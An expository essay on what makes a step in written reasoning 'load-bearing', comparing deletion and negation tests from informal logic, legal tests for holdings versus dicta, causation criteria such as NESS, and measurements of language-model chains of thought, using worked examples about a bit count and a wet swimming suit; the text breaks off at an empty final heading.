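# Load-Bearing Steps in Natural Language Reasoning: How to Define and Detect Them

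## Steps, conclusions and what "load-bearing" could mean

Reasoning in ordinary language usually involves several statements before the conclusion. Some support the conclusion, while others repeat a point, announce a plan or digress. A load-bearing step is a statement that does inferential work for the conclusion, and people in several fields have reason to look for one. An appeal court has to decide whether a verdict can stand without a piece of evidence. A researcher who studies language models wants to know whether the text a model writes before its answer contributed to the answer. But "inferential work" can mean several things, and a test that suits one meaning can give the wrong result for another.

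A step is one statement in a piece of reasoning. It may be a premise, which the reasoner states without deriving it from anything else in the text, or an intermediate conclusion, which the reasoner derives from earlier steps and uses to support later ones. Teachers of informal logic draw these relations as a diagram with arrows from reasons to the statements they support. Yanal (1991) points out in *Dependent and Independent Reasons* that such a diagram separates the main conclusion from the subconclusions and shows which statements have no reason offered for them.

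An idle step is a step, other than the conclusion, that nothing later in the reasoning draws on. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, gives an example. The argument concludes that Mars has no life from three premises: life would put the planet's atmosphere into an unstable equilibrium, the atmosphere is not in that state, and Mars is an asteroid. The third premise is false, but the argument is still conclusive because the other two are true and entail the conclusion on their own. A critic who refutes the asteroid claim has found a real error but has not weakened the case for the conclusion.

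How finely to divide a text into steps is partly a choice. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) treat each sentence as a unit in *Thought Anchors*, a study of which sentences matter in a language model's written reasoning. Sentences are more coherent than tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. In the solutions they analysed, about a third of the sentences were calculations, 15.5% stated or chose a plan, and 14% expressed doubt or backtracked. Without a sentence such as "I'll solve this by applying the area formula", the reasoner might have taken a different approach, even though the sentence is not a premise of anything.

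### Where the phrase comes from

A load-bearing wall holds up the part of a building above it, unlike a partition, which can easily be removed. Work at RAND, an American research institute, extended the metaphor to assumptions. From the late 1980s, its researchers helped the US Army with Army 21, an exercise in planning military doctrine up to thirty years ahead. Extrapolating trends worked badly over such a span, so the researchers instead took an existing plan, listed its assumptions about the future, and looked for those whose failure would matter.

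*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) called such an assumption "important" if its negation would lead to significant changes in the organisation's operations or plans. James Dewar's 2002 book of the same name replaced "important" with "load-bearing" and described these as the assumptions "upon which the success of the plan most heavily rests". The two wordings do not quite match. Suppose a firm assumes that its main rival will stay in the market, and the rival leaves. The firm will probably change its plan, although the old plan would have succeeded even better. The assumption was therefore important by the 1993 wording, but it is hard to see that the plan's success rested on it, as the 2002 wording requires.

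Dewar also distinguished "load-bearing" from "vulnerable". In a plan for a romantic dinner, the other person's availability is load-bearing whether the occasion is a first date or a spouse's birthday, but it is likely to fail only on the first date. Likewise, to find the weak point of an argument, a reader needs to know both how much depends on a step and how likely the step is to be false.

Dewar worried most about assumptions that nobody had written down. The planner of the dinner may never have considered whether the guest eats seafood. In 1987 the RAND team found that a proposed military doctrine depended on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons, and the finding led to changes in the doctrine. Arguments can also have unstated premises. An argument with a premise that the reader is expected to supply is called an enthymeme.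 A method that only deletes or scores the sentences on the page will miss a load-bearing premise of this kind.

Users of the discussion forum LessWrong have a related word, "crux". In the forum's definition, written by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, a belief C is a crux for a belief B if changing one's mind about C would also change one's mind a lot about B. This is a matter of degree, since a fall in confidence from 90% to 10% is a bigger change than a fall from 90% to 60%. Finding one's cruxes takes introspection, and *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in a handbook from the Center for Applied Rationality (which runs workshops on reasoning), mentions a separate preparatory class on how to do it.

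The forum's own example shows that a crux need not be a step in the reasoning. Among the cruxes for "it's raining", Bensinger and colleagues list seeing and feeling the water, not being in a dream, and not being the victim of a trick by aliens. Someone who came to believe that aliens were tricking them would lose much of their reason to think it's raining, but people don't infer rain from the absence of such a trick.

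### Three questions in one phrase

"Load-bearing" runs together three questions, which it helps to name:

- Need: does the argument, as a set of statements offered in support, require this step?
- Origin: did the reasoner's conclusion actually come from it?
- Confidence: does a reader's trust in the conclusion depend on it?

A small example shows how these meanings differ. Nadia writes to a friend that the museum closes on Mondays, that today is Monday, and that the museum is therefore closed. The argument needs the step "today is Monday", because the rule applies to today only if today is a Monday. But Nadia didn't reach her conclusion from that step. She had walked past at noon, seen the shutters down, and looked up the rule afterwards to have something tidy to write. The friend's confidence doesn't depend on the step either, because the friend trusts Nadia on anything to do with that street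 and would have believed "it's closed" on its own. If Nadia sent the same message to a colleague who suspected her of wanting to skip the outing, the colleague would check a calendar before believing her, so the colleague's confidence would depend on the step.

Both readers saw the same message, so the question of confidence can't be answered without specifying whose confidence is meant and what that person already believes. The question of origin is about Nadia's history. The message is poor evidence of that, and it would be better to find out who was on the street at noon. Only the question of need can be answered by studying the argument itself.

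Hitchcock makes a similar distinction when discussing relevance. On this view, whether a reason counts for or against a conclusion depends on the reason and the conclusion in their context, not on what the arguer believed or intended. This is a claim about need, and it does not settle the question of origin. Dewar's load-bearing assumptions also concern need, but for a plan rather than an argument. A crux is closest to confidence, except that the reader and the reasoner are the same person.

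### The bit-count argument

Two worked examples, one formal and one informal, make the differences easier to test. The formal problem, which Bogdan and colleagues used as a case study, is to find how many bits the hexadecimal number 66666 has when written in binary. Hexadecimal is base 16, binary is base 2 and uses only the digits 0 and 1, and a bit is a binary digit. A solution might run as follows.

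1. The number has five hexadecimal digits.
2. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, which makes twenty bits with leading zeros included.
3. The leading 6 is 0110 in binary, so one zero drops, leaving nineteen.
4. The number is 419,430 in decimal.
5. It lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so it has nineteen bits.
6. It is even.

Steps 1 to 3 reach the answer by counting digits, and steps 4 and 5 reach it again by size. Each route is a minimal support, meaning a set of steps that is sufficient for the conclusion but would not be if any step were removed. This assumes that a derived step counts only together with its grounds. (A reader who took step 5 on trust could do without step 4, but would then be treating step 5 as a premise.) Since there are two such sets, the conclusion has redundant support. Step 6 is true and follows from step 4, but it is idle because neither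 route needs it.

Redundant and idle steps are easy to confuse, because an argument can keep its conclusion without either kind. The dropped zero in step 3 is redundant rather than idle, because it completes one of the two routes to the conclusion. A hasty reader who had only steps 1 and 2 would answer twenty.

The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied began with twenty bits. It then converted the number to decimal, got 419,430, and derived nineteen bits from that. It noted the conflict with its earlier figure and rechecked the arithmetic, but only in sentence 66 did it explain that leading zeros do not count. The digit-counting route in the tidy six-step version depends entirely on dropping the leading zero, yet the model had written nineteen before it mentioned that zero. Its chance of a correct answer rose sharply at sentence 13, which started the decimal conversion and would not appear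 in the tidy version. In this recorded case, the step that the tidy argument needs differs from the step that led to the answer, at least as far as the written order is a guide to what produced it.

Bogdan and colleagues say that their analyses do not yet fully cover sentences that have several independent sufficient causes. The bit-count argument has that structure, so it is a useful test.

### The swimming argument

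The informal example, like most everyday arguments, does not prove its conclusion: his swimming suit is wet; his hair is plastered down; therefore he has been swimming. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, takes it from a 2011 book by Freeman and treats its structure as open to dispute, since one can reasonably read the premises as either linked (supporting the conclusion only together) or convergent (each supporting it separately).

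We can use numbers to measure how much each sign contributes. Suppose the probability that he has been swimming is 0.2 before an observer sees either sign. Suppose each sign appears with probability 0.9 if he swam and 0.1 if he did not, and that the signs are independent in both cases. These figures are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

The calculation is simplest in odds. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each sign is nine times as likely if he swam as if he did not, so each multiplies the odds by nine. One sign brings them to 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 0.692. Both signs bring them to 20.25, a probability of 20.25/21.25, or 0.953.

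Every step in the swimming argument supports the conclusion, though neither sign is strictly indispensable. Either sign alone makes the conclusion more likely than not, but both are needed to reach a probability of 0.9. So whether one sign "suffices" depends on the threshold the observer picks, whereas in the bit-count argument the word has a plain meaning without one.

The final probability also depends heavily on the assumption that the two signs are independent. Standing under a garden hose, for example, would give a man both a wet suit and flat hair. If the two signs always came together, whether or not he had swum, the second would add nothing and the probability would stay at 0.692.

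### From steps to measurements

A chain of thought is the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer. In the twenty solutions that Bogdan and colleagues analysed, it averaged 144 sentences. A rollout is one sampled continuation of a model's reasoning from a given point to a final answer. Models choose their words partly at random, so rollouts from the same point can end differently. Researchers estimate the probability of an answer from that point as the share of rollouts that end in it. If 63 of 100 rollouts end in "nineteen", the estimate is 0.63, with a standard error of about 0.05.

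Entropy measures how uncertain an observer with a given set of probabilities is about the answer. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible answers, and is measured in bits (here units of information, not digits as before). Two equally likely answers give an entropy of 1 bit. In the swimming argument, the observer starts with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, which give an entropy of 0.72 bits.

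Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), measures how much one set of probabilities, p, differs from another, q. It is zero only when the two sets are the same. Suppose that without a certain step a model answers "twenty" 90% of the time and "nineteen" 10% of the time, and that with the step the percentages swap. The divergence is 2.54 bits, but the entropy is 0.47 bits both before and after, because the same two probabilities are now attached to opposite answers. A researcher who tracked only entropy would conclude that the step had done nothing. Swapping p and q generally changes the divergence, so a reported value means little unless the researcher says which set came first.

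Four families of measure build on these ideas. Counterfactual deletion removes the step and checks how, if at all, the conclusion changes. Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of an earlier cause's effect on the answer passes through the step. Dependency tracking works back from the conclusion through the derivation and marks every step used to reach it. Information gain measures how much uncertainty about the answer falls when the step is added.

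These definitions give different results for the dropped zero in step 3 of the bit-count argument. If the step is deleted, the decimal route still gives nineteen, so the step has no weight under the deletion test. A dependency graph that records both routes has an arrow from the step towards the conclusion. The step's information gain is large for a reader who sees it before the decimal route and none for a reader who sees it afterwards. Mediation analysis gives no result until somebody specifies the process, human or machine, that produced the answer.

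## Removing or negating a premise in a written argument

Judges in common-law countries routinely have to identify the load-bearing steps in other judges' reasoning. When an appeal court decides a case, its holding binds lower courts in later cases, but its passing remarks, called dicta, are not binding. Opinions seldom label which is which. *Defining Dicta* (Abramowicz and Stearns, 2005) reviews the definitions that judges and scholars have proposed. The most influential one defines a dictum as a statement that the decision did not require.

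The American legal scholar Eugene Wambaugh gave a test for this in 1894 and promised that even a beginner could apply it. Courts still cite it. It has three steps:

1. Write out carefully the proposition of law that the case supposedly establishes.
2. Insert a word that reverses its meaning.
3. Ask whether the decision could have been the same if the court had accepted the reversed proposition and had it in mind.

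If the decision could have been the same, the original proposition is a dictum.

For example, in *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a medical school that had set aside sixteen of its hundred places for members of certain minorities. Allan Bakke, a white applicant whom the school had rejected, sued. Justice Powell, whose opinion delivered the Court's judgment, concluded that the programme violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In reaching this conclusion, he stated that the guarantee covers white people. If that statement were reversed, Bakke could not have won on this ground, so it is part of the holding. Powell also stated that a university has a compelling interest in a diverse student body. This statement is a dictum, because reversing it would only weaken the school's defence and leave the decision unchanged.

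### Two sufficient grounds

Wambaugh's test has a problem when a court gives two reasons, each sufficient for its decision. Suppose a court strikes down a state law for violating both equal protection and due process. If either ground is reversed, the other is still enough to strike down the law. Under the test, both grounds are therefore dicta and the opinion has no holding, even though the court would have made binding law if it had given only one of them.

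Judge Alex Kozinski raised this objection in *United States v. Johnson* (2001), a federal appeals case in the Ninth Circuit in which his colleague Judge Tashima had relied on the definition by necessity. Kozinski asked whether the result would change if either ground were removed, whereas Wambaugh would have reversed the grounds. The result would not change, so neither ground was necessary, and on Tashima's view both were dicta. The Supreme Court had long before held otherwise in *Woods v. Interstate Realty*, ruling that when a court gives several grounds for its ruling, "none can be relegated to the category of obiter dictum".

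Either legal ground is enough to support the judgment, just as either route in the bit-count argument is enough to reach "nineteen", so a deletion test that removes one at a time detects neither. Abramowicz and Stearns point out that a judge could abuse this by adding a second sufficient ground to let a party win without creating a precedent, since each ground would cancel the other's authority. Wambaugh partly accepted this consequence, writing that a case with two such grounds could not be an authority "of the strongest sort" on either, though it had some authority on each.

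Kozinski's solution was to redefine "necessarily" so that a court "necessarily" decided an issue if it undeniably did decide it, with an exception for remarks made casually or without analysis. Abramowicz and Stearns judge this untenable or at least incomplete, because it would let judges make law on any question they chose to discuss properly. They have a similar complaint about the legal scholar Michael Dorf, who would count both grounds partly because the court considered both carefully.

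Another repair keeps the requirement of necessity but exempts alternative grounds from it. That removes the anomaly, but the requirement still needs a justification everywhere else, and the exemption does not cover every problem case. In *Hopwood v. Texas* (1996), three appeal judges agreed to strike down a law school's admissions programme. Two of them ruled that a school may not use race to promote diversity. The third thought the programme unlawful on much narrower grounds. The broad ruling was unnecessary, since the narrow one would have produced the same result, yet Abramowicz and Stearns see no question that it was the holding. If necessity were the rule, a law professor could remove the original ruling's authority years later by thinking of a narrower ground.

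They instead define a holding as the propositions along the path or paths of reasoning that the court chose, provided that the court actually decided them, they rest on the facts of the case, and they lead to the judgment. What the court could have done no longer matters. If the court gives two sufficient grounds, it has chosen two paths, and both count. The broad ruling in *Hopwood* counts because the court chose that path, whatever other paths were open. Powell's remark about diversity leads away from the judgment, so it is presumptively a dictum.

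This definition works because an opinion publicly records how the court reached its judgment, and because precedent depends on what a court decided rather than on how well it reasoned. Even an indefensible step can therefore be part of a holding. But a later reader may want to know whether the judgment would stand without one of its grounds, which requires a deletion test because the definition doesn't cover it.

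### Linked premises and Walton's five tests

Teachers of informal logic arrived at much the same tests by asking whether a critic can defeat an argument by refuting one premise or must refute them all. In a 1950 textbook, Monroe Beardsley called an argument convergent when several independent reasons support one conclusion, divergent when one reason supports several conclusions, and serial when a statement is both a conclusion and a reason for a further one. In the 1970s Stephen Thomas kept "convergent" and contrasted it with "linked", his term for reasons that support a conclusion in combination. The pair became a standard classroom topic, although Beardsley had lost interest by then. Hitchcock reports in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* that convergence appears only in a quiz in the second edition of Beardsley's textbook and not at all in the third.

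Whether a court assesses arguments separately or together can affect its decision. *Evaluating Tests For Reconstructing The Structure Of Legal Argumentation* (1998) describes a case that reached the Dutch Supreme Court in 1992. A boat owner named Van der Vlies had bought a plot on the Spanish Water and demanded the yacht basin that, he said, the original owner had agreed to build there. He gave six arguments that an agreement existed. The appeal court assessed them one at a time and found no agreement. He appealed again, complaining that arguments that carried no weight separately might carry some together.

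In a 1996 book, Douglas Walton collected the textbook tests for telling linked premises from convergent ones. Four of them come from combining two choices. The tester either supposes that one premise is false or suspends it, treating it as neither proved nor known to be true. The tester then asks either whether the conclusion has lost all its support or whether it no longer has enough. If the answer is yes, the premises are linked; otherwise they are convergent. A fifth test compares degrees of support. *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) goes through all five, using the swimming argument as an example.

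With the figures from the first section, the probability that the man has been swimming starts at 0.2, rises to 0.692 with one sign and reaches 0.953 with both. If we suspend the premise about his hair, the wet suit is the only remaining sign and the probability falls to 0.692. The conclusion still has support, because 0.692 is well above 0.2.

Supposing that the hair premise is false has a different effect, because the observer now believes that the man's hair is not plastered down. The probability of this is 0.1 for a swimmer and 0.9 for anyone else, so it divides the odds by nine. The wet suit had multiplied them by nine, so the odds return to 0.25 and the probability to 0.2, which leaves the conclusion with no support.

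| Test | Probability after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity, no support | 0.2 | Linked |
| Falsity, insufficient support | 0.2 | Linked |
| Suspension, no support | 0.692 | Convergent |
| Suspension, insufficient support | 0.692 | Convergent if the reader requires 0.65, linked if the reader requires 0.9 |

Scholars would normally call the argument convergent, according to Yu and Zenker. Only one of the four tests delivers that result without conditions.

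The degree-of-support test, which has several versions, was meant to avoid all-or-nothing answers. For Thomas, premises are linked if removing one weakens the support for the conclusion. By that rule the swimming argument is linked, and so is nearly every argument whose premises all contribute something. Robert Yanal required the support to be *much* weaker, which is more sensible but leaves the reader to decide what counts as "much". Malcolm Acock called premises linked if their joint support is greater than the sum of the support each gives separately.

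The result of Acock's comparison depends on how one measures support. Suppose the measure is the rise in probability. Each sign alone raises the probability of swimming by 0.492, for a sum of 0.985, while both together raise it by only 0.753, so the premises are not linked. Now suppose swimming is rarer, with a starting probability of 0.01. One sign raises it to 0.083 and both raise it to 0.45. The joint rise of 0.44 is three times the sum of the separate rises, so the same premises are linked. If one instead measures support by the rise in the logarithm of the odds, the joint support equals the sum in both cases, because each sign multiplies the odds by nine whatever the starting probability.

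A court would also have to invent the numbers. *Evaluating Tests For Reconstructing The Structure Of Legal Argumentation* applies Walton's preferred version, which compares the joint support with the sum of the separate supports, to a Dutch employment case. An employer wanted to dismiss a Mr Jones for misbehaviour and for charging more hours than he had worked. If the first ground is worth 2, the second 3 and the two together 7, it is hard to say whether the increase from 5 to 7 is large enough to make them linked. The judge decided the case without settling whether they were linked, ruling that the grounds did not justify dismissal either separately or together. The employer therefore could not complain that the court had misread the structure of the case.

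### Leaving a premise out and contradicting it

Deletion and negation give different results in the swimming argument because deleting the hair premise leaves the observer ignorant about the man's hair, while negating it gives the observer new evidence against swimming. A negation test therefore combines the effect of losing a premise's support with the effect of adding evidence against the conclusion.

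Vorobej (1994), in *The TRUE Test of Linkage*, gives an example in which removing a premise and negating it have very different effects. Someone argues that all queens are rich from twenty-six premises, one for each queen from Anne to Zenobia. Removing the premise about Queen Beatrix leaves twenty-five others that support the conclusion almost as well, but negating it makes the conclusion false. Vorobej adds that proving a premise false is one of the more demanding ways to attack it. A critic may only be able to show that the premise is highly controversial, and the negation test does not cover that case.

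Negation can fail completely on a formal argument. Step 5 of the bit-count argument places the number in the range from 2¹⁸ up to 2¹⁹, which contains all nineteen-bit numbers. If the step is deleted, counting digits still gives nineteen. If it is negated, the number cannot have nineteen bits, but the digit-counting steps still imply that it does, so anyone who tries Wambaugh's third question here has to reason from a contradiction.

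Deleting a premise can also be understood in more than one way. Hitchcock (2015), in *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage*, recounts a dispute between Walton and James Freeman, who had told students to block one premise completely out of their minds and see whether the other still gave a reason for the conclusion. Walton tried this on a standard example, whose premises textbooks call linked: an action is morally acceptable if it promotes the best interests of everyone concerned and violates nobody's rights; active euthanasia sometimes does this; therefore it is sometimes morally acceptable. Walton thought that with either premise suspended, the other still gave the conclusion some support, presumably because the suspended premise might be true. Freeman replied that he had meant something stronger. The tester should take the position of someone who has no idea that the premise is true,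 and such a person would not see why the other premise is relevant.

Doubting a premise can weaken an argument more than omitting it. One of Hitchcock's examples in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* is an argument that physicians should not deceive patients about their medical status. The first premise is that everyone would agree on reflection that the consequences would be worse if the public knew physicians did this than if the public knew they did not. The second is that violating the rule against deception is not justified under those conditions. A reader who finds the second premise questionable should think the argument weak. If the argument had never mentioned that premise, the same reader might reasonably have found the rest moderately persuasive. So anyone who tests a premise by removing it has to specify whether the reader rejects it, doubts it or has never considered it.

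### How much support is enough

Neither deletion nor negation avoids the problem in the last row of the table. The result changes with the probability the reader requires, even though the signs and the evidence each one provides stay the same.

Goddu (2006), in *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, isolates this dependence with an argument about a die that someone picks at random and rolls: the die is red; it shows an odd number; therefore it is a cube. How far each premise supports the conclusion depends on which dice could have been picked. Goddu's published sets contain a slip, because only the cubes in them can show an odd number, so the second premise would establish the conclusion by itself. The example works if the blue dice are four-sided and carry only odd numbers, while the four-sided red dice carry only even ones.

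Suppose one die is drawn at random from eight red cubes, a red four-sided die and a blue die that isn't a cube, and then rolled. The cubes show an odd number half the time, the four-sided die never does, and the blue die always does. Learning only that the die is red makes the probability that it is a cube 8/9, and learning only that it shows an odd number makes it 0.8. Learning both makes it certain that the die is a cube. A critic therefore has to remove both premises if the context requires a probability of 0.75, but only one if it requires certainty.

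If we add nine more blue dice, an odd number alone gives a probability of only 0.29, so at 0.75 the critic must attack the claim that the die is red and can ignore the other premise. With a single red cube, eight four-sided red dice and eight blue ones, neither premise alone takes the probability above 0.12, so removing either is enough. The argument has the same words and logical form in every case, so a critic cannot tell from the form which premises to attack.

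Vorobej tried to avoid using a threshold. His test removes one premise at a time and checks whether the type of support falls, where the only types are conclusive, partial and none. If at least one removal lowers the type, the argument is linked. The swimming argument has partial support with both signs and with only one, so it is convergent whatever probability the reader demands, which matches the usual intuition. However, a fall from 0.953 to 0.692 makes no difference under this test, while a fall from certainty to 0.99 makes an argument linked. Vorobej defends the second result by arguing that some people, in some contexts, may justifiably lose interest in an argument once it stops being conclusive.

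The test also cannot detect load-bearing steps in arguments for mathematical truths. For Vorobej, support is conclusive when the premises are inconsistent with the denial of the conclusion. The denial of a mathematical truth is inconsistent by itself, so removing premises never lowers the support. If we take the digit-counting route alone and delete the step about the dropped zero, the remaining steps still conclusively support "nineteen" by this definition, though a reader who had only those steps would answer "twenty". Vorobej notes that arguments for necessary truths are exceptions and says it would not be fair to credit them with a weak link, but the dropped zero looks very much like one.

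With more than two premises, it also matters whether the tester removes one premise or keeps only one. Queen Anne's wealth by itself is poor evidence about queens in general, so testing each premise in isolation classifies the twenty-six-queen argument as linked. Vorobej's test removes one premise at a time and classifies the argument as convergent. He prefers removal because critics normally examine a premise with the rest of the argument in place.

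### Evaluating an argument in order to analyse it

Yu and Zenker trace much of this trouble to the tests' reliance on strength of support. One of their objections is that the tests treat the same premise inconsistently. Most people would call the swimming argument convergent, but they would call a similar argument linked: his swimming suit is wet; a wet swimming suit implies that one has been swimming; therefore he has been swimming. If each convergent premise suffices on its own and no linked premise does, then the wet suit suffices in the first argument but not in the second, although the premise and the conclusion are the same.

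One could reply that the first argument relies on an unstated connection between wet suits and swimming, and that the tester should write in such premises before starting. Yu and Zenker answer that the tester must then do the same for the second argument. After removing its connecting premise, the tester writes it back in, so the two stated premises no longer depend on each other and the linked argument becomes convergent.

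Keeping the same observer throughout may resolve the inconsistency. The figure of 0.692 for a wet suit alone applies to an observer who already knows how often swimmers and other people have wet suits. In either argument, that observer can still reach 0.692 without the connecting premise, while an observer who lacks that knowledge can infer nothing from the wet suit. The inconsistency appears when the tester switches observers partway through, which is easy to do because none of the five tests requires the tester to specify an observer.

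Their other main objection is that the tests rely on assumptions about whether the premises are true and how well they support the conclusion. To test whether the wet suit suffices without the hair, the tester has to assume that the suit is wet and that a wet suit is good evidence of swimming. Yu later illustrated the problem with an argument that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. These look like two separate reasons. But both are false, so when the tester suspends one, the other gives the conclusion no support, and the premises are linked according to the suspension/no-support test. If air conditioners became cheaper and easier to install than fans, the same sentences would have a different structure.

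This leads to the objection that the tests, in Yu and Zenker's phrase, "put the cart before the horse". On the usual view, an analyst first works out an argument's structure and then judges its strength, but these tests use judgements of strength to find the structure. Vorobej had already answered a version of this objection by arguing that evaluation has many stages, and that a rough early judgement of support can direct the later ones, for instance by sending the critic straight to the most doubtful premise of a linked argument. Hitchcock, by contrast, writes in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, "Better just to do the evaluation and forget about the classification."

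This objection matters less for finding load-bearing steps than for diagramming arguments. Deciding whether a conclusion needs a step requires judging how well the premises support the conclusion. A tester can state the assumptions behind that judgment, for example that the conclusion needs this premise if the other premises are true and the conclusion must reach a probability of 0.9. A critic can use that result even if it doesn't show the argument's structure in general.

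### Classification without strength

Yu replied to the problem in 2025 by dropping strength and counting argument schemes, which are common patterns of everyday reasoning such as argument from sign or argument from expert opinion. An argument is linked if it can fit only one scheme, only once, and convergent if it can fit several schemes or the same one more than once. The swimming argument is convergent because it can contain two arguments from sign. The neighbouring argument is linked because it contains only one, with the second premise stating the connection. On this account the wet suit is a sign in both arguments, and the inconsistency disappears.

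The count does not depend on whether the premises are true, so the presupposition problem also disappears. The count also does not depend on how finely the arguer divides the premises. For example, an arguer could use two premises or four to argue that a company is a good investment because Warren Buffett, an expert in investing, recommends it, and either version would be a single argument from expert opinion. Yu concedes that schemes overlap and that the existing lists might not cover every argument, but replies that one compendium already has sixty-five schemes and that a borderline argument adds the same number to the count whichever label the analyst chooses.

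This makes the diagram cleaner, but it does not show a critic which premises the conclusion depends on. By Yu's criterion, the swimming argument is convergent whether the reader requires 0.65 or 0.9, even though losing one sign defeats it at 0.9. It is also convergent if the two signs always occur together, in which case the second adds nothing to the first.

Freeman developed a criterion with a similar limitation. Freeman looks for an element that joins two premises of the underlying rule of inference and is absent from its conclusion. In the argument "Petersen is a Swede; most Swedes are not Catholic; so Petersen is probably not Catholic," being a Swede joins the premises. Hitchcock grants that the criterion is often easy to apply. But it misses some arguments that fail when a critic refutes a single premise, and it includes others that the arguer can easily rescue after such a refutation.

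Hitchcock is more sceptical. In *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* he treats linkage and convergence as ways in which premises support a conclusion, and only by extension as kinds of argument. Premises converge when they fall into groups that are each relevant on their own. If some premises turn out to be false or irrelevant, the reader must use clues to decide how to treat the argument. The word "besides" may introduce a separate reason, and a list of symptoms before a diagnosis suggests separate signs. These decisions are more or less reasonable rather than correct or incorrect, and there may be "no fact of the matter" when the clues are evenly balanced.

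He also denies that linkage implies anything about the effect of losing a premise. His argument about life on Mars has linked support, but it is no weaker after a critic refutes its unneeded premise that Mars is an asteroid. So even if there is no fact about whether an argument is linked, there can still be a fact about whether its conclusion survives the loss of a given premise, once we specify the reader and the standard of proof.

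Goddu suspects that there is no coherent distinction between linked and convergent premises, and argues that it would not be worth drawing anyway. Its supposed main use is to tell critics which premises to refute, but the dice example shows that this depends on how much support each premise gives and how much the context requires. *Walton on Argument Structure* (Goddu, 2007) sets out a procedure for evaluating arguments without classifying premises as linked or convergent. The evaluator finds the conclusions and the premises offered for each, checks whether the premises are sufficient by whatever standard is in force, and then checks the premises themselves. When a premise fails, the evaluator removes it and checks again whether the rest are sufficient.

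This method deletes a premise only where there is already reason to reject it, and it works for arguments whose premises are hard to sort into groups. One of Goddu's examples is: P; Q; if P or Q, then R; therefore R. The conclusion requires the conditional but only one of P and Q. The conditional therefore belongs in a group with P and in another with Q, which a scheme that puts every premise in exactly one group cannot represent.

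Another example has ten thousand premises, each reporting that an observed raven was black, and concludes that the next raven will be black. Goddu supposes that successfully challenging one report would not defeat the conclusion, but successfully challenging two would. A tester who deletes one report at a time, restoring each before deleting the next, will find every premise dispensable.

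## Steps backed up by other steps

Deleting one step at a time fails as a test on both Goddu's ten thousand ravens and the bit-count argument because each conclusion has more support than it needs. In the bit-count argument, a test of simple necessity therefore gives the same result for step 5, which completes a route to the answer, and step 6, an irrelevant remark that the number is even.

Testing for sufficiency doesn't help either, because no step is sufficient alone and every step, including step 6, belongs to at least one sufficient set, the set of all six. Step 5 differs from step 6 in belonging to a *minimal* support, a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any step were removed. *Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) counts a fact in a database as relevant to a query's answer if it belongs to at least one minimal support for that answer. By this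 criterion, steps 1 to 3 (the digit route) and steps 4 and 5 (the size route) are relevant, and step 6 is not.

The criterion suits "monotone" queries, where adding a fact never removes an answer. Deduction works like this, but everyday reasoning often doesn't. A wet swimming suit suggests a swim, but much less strongly if we learn that it has been raining all afternoon. In such reasoning, a few steps can be sufficient for a conclusion even when the whole argument is not, and a step in a minimal support may add no support for the conclusion when all the other steps are included.

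### The necessary element of a sufficient set

Lawyers have the same problem with causes. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the usual "but-for" test, a fire caused the loss only if the house would have survived without it. The house would still have burned down with only one of the fires, so by this test neither caused the loss.

Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace the standard repair to a 1959 book by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, who counted a condition as causally relevant if it is needed to complete some set of conditions jointly sufficient for the result. In 1985 Wright named this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Each fire passes the test because it is sufficient together with oxygen, fuel and a house, and those three are not sufficient without it. The test also works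 when no single contribution is enough. If three directors vote for a measure that needs two votes, each vote completes a pair. Similarly, any 9,999 of the raven reports are sufficient and 9,998 are not, so every report belongs to a minimal support.

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) reached a related idea by asking what experts mean when they say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned stove could have started a fire, and it was not sufficient, since it also needed something flammable nearby. Mackie called it an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. Formally, A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. Step 3 of the bit-count argument fits this definition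 if X is steps 1 and 2 and Y covers every other route to nineteen, including routes that nobody wrote down.

Before saying that A caused P, Mackie also required that X be present and that every alternative in Y that did not include A be absent. The bit-count argument fails the second requirement because the size route is also written out. Mackie accepted a similar result for a barn set alight at the same moment by lightning and a tramp's cigarette, because he thought people would hesitate to say that either one caused the fire. Wright and Puppe reply that almost everyone treats both as causes in such cases. In any case, the requirement suits arguments poorly, since a second proof does not stop the first from being a proof.

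Wright and Puppe disagree about one of the difficulties with NESS. Suppose a measure needs two votes to pass, and one shareholder casts two votes for it while another casts one. The first shareholder's votes are sufficient alone, so no minimal sufficient set contains the second shareholder's vote. Wright would still count that vote, by describing the first contribution as "at least one vote", which then needs another to complete the set, but Puppe would not. In a written argument, this becomes a dispute about how to divide the text. If a conclusion needs any two of three reasons and one sentence states two of them, the sentence with the third reason belongs to no minimal sufficient set. If the longer sentence is split in two, the sentence with the third reason does belong to one.

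A more serious problem is the meaning of "sufficient". Suppose a woman drinks a lethal poison that has no antidote, and someone beheads her before it takes effect. The poison guaranteed her death, so it seems to be part of a sufficient set, but it did not kill her. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the NESS test does not define sufficiency and that a definition is "sorely needed". Wright answers that a set is causally sufficient only if every condition in the relevant causal law was met. Here the conditions were all met for death by bleeding but not for death by poisoning. This gives the right result, but only to someone who knows how she died. The steps of a written argument support its conclusion whether or not anyone reasoned through them, so NESS can identify which steps support "nineteen" but not which of them led someone to it.

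### Halpern and Pearl's actual causes

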